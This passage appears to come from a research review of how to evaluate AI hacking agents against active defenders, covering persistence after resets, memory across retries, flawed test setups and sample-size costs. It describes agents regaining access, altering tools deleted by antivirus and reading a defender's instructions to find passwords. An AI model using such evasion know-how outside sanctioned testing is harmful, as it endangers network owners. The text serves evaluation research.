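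Other researchers have published results with defenders that do respond. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is the most detailed, but it gave the attacker unequal amounts of time. With no defender on the military network, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over all 15 machines, and it took over only 3 in the first session, which lasted about four hours. Each defended run lasted less than seven hours. The researchers ended those runs because the attacker had stopped making progress, so more time might not have helped. Still, equal time would have made the defenders' effect clearer.

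In one of those defended runs, a smaller model put its firewall rules on its own machine and never noticed the attack. The attacker still gained nothing, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, so the attacker's failure was not evidence that the AI defended well. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the researchers think their results probably overestimate how well the defenders detect intruders.

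The paper's summary figures also need checking against its detailed results. The summary describes the undefended attack on the 30-machine network as a 100% success, but the detailed results show 20 of 30 flags.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight simulated company networks. Some networks have antivirus software, or an AI defender that reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. Some machines restart periodically, so an agent has to keep a way back in. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, averaged 32% across three attempts and reached 44% when only the best of the three counted. These scores combine all eight networks, so they don't show how much the defences lowered them. The testers also reset the networks between runs.

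*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can secure lasting access to a system. It isolates the effect of built-in security controls by running agents on the same 128 tasks with the controls on and off. With the controls on, success rates fell by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. Agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error and repeated the command with small changes. Liu and colleagues saw more adaptation when antivirus software deleted an agent's tool, because agents could alter the tool and quickly regain access. Tests of memory should therefore include several kinds of defence, since an agent may learn from one kind but not another.

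A defender can also reset the environment. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) describes a defence that rebuilds compromised containers, which deletes the attacker's programs. The AI attacker periodically checks whether its cryptocurrency miners are still running and breaks in again if they aren't. Checking more often would let it mine more but also make it more likely to be detected. A test like this combines a restored target with an attacker that remembers how it got in.

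None of these tests appears to vary memory and the state of the target separately.

### Changing targets, real systems and live competitions

In *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2*, Ethiack, a company that sells automated penetration testing, proposes something close to the missing experiment. An agent would run repeatedly on the same target, with and without memory of earlier runs, and on targets that change between runs. The paper reports results only for three independent runs merged together, so they measure the benefit of variety between runs, not of memory.

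Merging the runs improved every agent's overall score, even though no run could learn from another. The benefit varied because one agent made 75% of its correct findings in all three runs, while another using the same model had much less overlap. Merging can also accumulate false alarms, which lowered the first agent's score on one target.

Tests on real systems avoid some of the simplifications of simulated networks, but they usually still reset the environment between runs. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real phones, routers and software with their normal defences, and every run starts from the same configuration. A tester could let the agent keep its memory between runs without changing the target. Irregular also suggests a future version in which the agent must reach its goal without triggering specified alerts or rate limits. This would measure detection, but it would show how detection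 affects a retry only if the target kept its alerts and blocks between attempts.

A tester could also copy a real organisation's systems together with their monitoring, as UK AISI did with its research platform. The tester could then leave one copy damaged and restore another.

In live competitions, nobody restores the network after a mistake. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025, and in two of them student teams defended networks against human attackers who could adapt. Claude came 6th of 9 in a 16-hour regional contest and 10th of 28 in an eight-hour qualifier, though the attackers in the qualifier targeted it less aggressively than they did the human teams. These results are old and concern defence, but they show the kinds of problems that a long, uninterrupted test can reveal.

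One server played an animation of an aquarium whenever someone logged in. Its text pictures of fish filled Claude's context window, and the software summarised them for a new copy of Claude, which forgot that it had been trying to log in. The server was the same each time, but the agent had lost the information it needed to deal with the server.

A competition happens only once, so it can't show how the same team would have done after a reset. It may also be impossible to repeat later. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* notes that earlier tests that relied on Battlegrounds, a live attack-and-defence platform, can't be reproduced because the training company Hack The Box discontinued it.

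### Broken attackers and uneven defenders

Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. The defender's position also affects the results. On a six-machine network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacker facing a defender on one web server still captured four of six flags by going through an identical server next to it. A defender with access to all six machines stopped the attack completely and cost $2.81. Testers should therefore use the same defenders in every condition and report results for each defender separately. They also need to repeat runs, because an AI defender may act differently each time.

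Faults in a test can make a defender look effective. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes an automated attacker that broke down. The researchers noticed only when they compared their defenders with one that did nothing, and it did very well. They then began each day with an undefended round to check that the attacker worked. In another case, blocking a machine also stopped its alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there.

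Attackers in a test can also learn things they couldn't learn in a real attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacker shared a computer with the defender, read the defender's instructions and found administrator passwords in them. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines. In a test of memory, a leak like this could make notes that are carried over look far more valuable than they are.

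### The cost of detecting a modest gain

If plain retries succeed 20% of the time, a tester needs about 290 failures in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. A 7-point gain requires about 570, and a 5-point gain about 1,090. These figures apply when each condition has its own unrelated failures. Retrying the same failures in every condition should reduce the number, and Ye and colleagues estimated 106 to 210 bugs for a 7-point gain.

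Retrying 570 failures once under each of five conditions would take 2,850 runs. These would cost about $29,000 at $10 each, the average cost of AISI's runs with 50 million tokens, or about $480,000 at $168 each, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Neither total includes the cost of the first attempts or the defenders.

It is even harder to tell whether memory helps less on a damaged network than on a restored one. In the invented example, memory adds 8 points on the damaged network and 10 on the restored one. With 300 failures and the conditions treated as separate samples, that 2-point difference would be uncertain by about 9 points in either direction.

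The number of networks may limit the test more than money does. A range like Zero Energy takes months to build, and 300 failures on a single network would mostly show how memory helps on that network. Smaller ranges would allow more variety, but they may leave out the long chains of steps where memory could matter most.

Testers can save some money by choosing runs carefully. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Ethiack found that testing a selected subset of its targets could cost about 40% as much as testing the full set, with scores that still correlated above 0.8 with the full results. But Ethiack chose its subset to preserve the differences between agents, and a subset that does this well could still leave out the tasks on which memory makes a difference. Testers would also need to check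 that the subset shows the same effect of memory as the full set.
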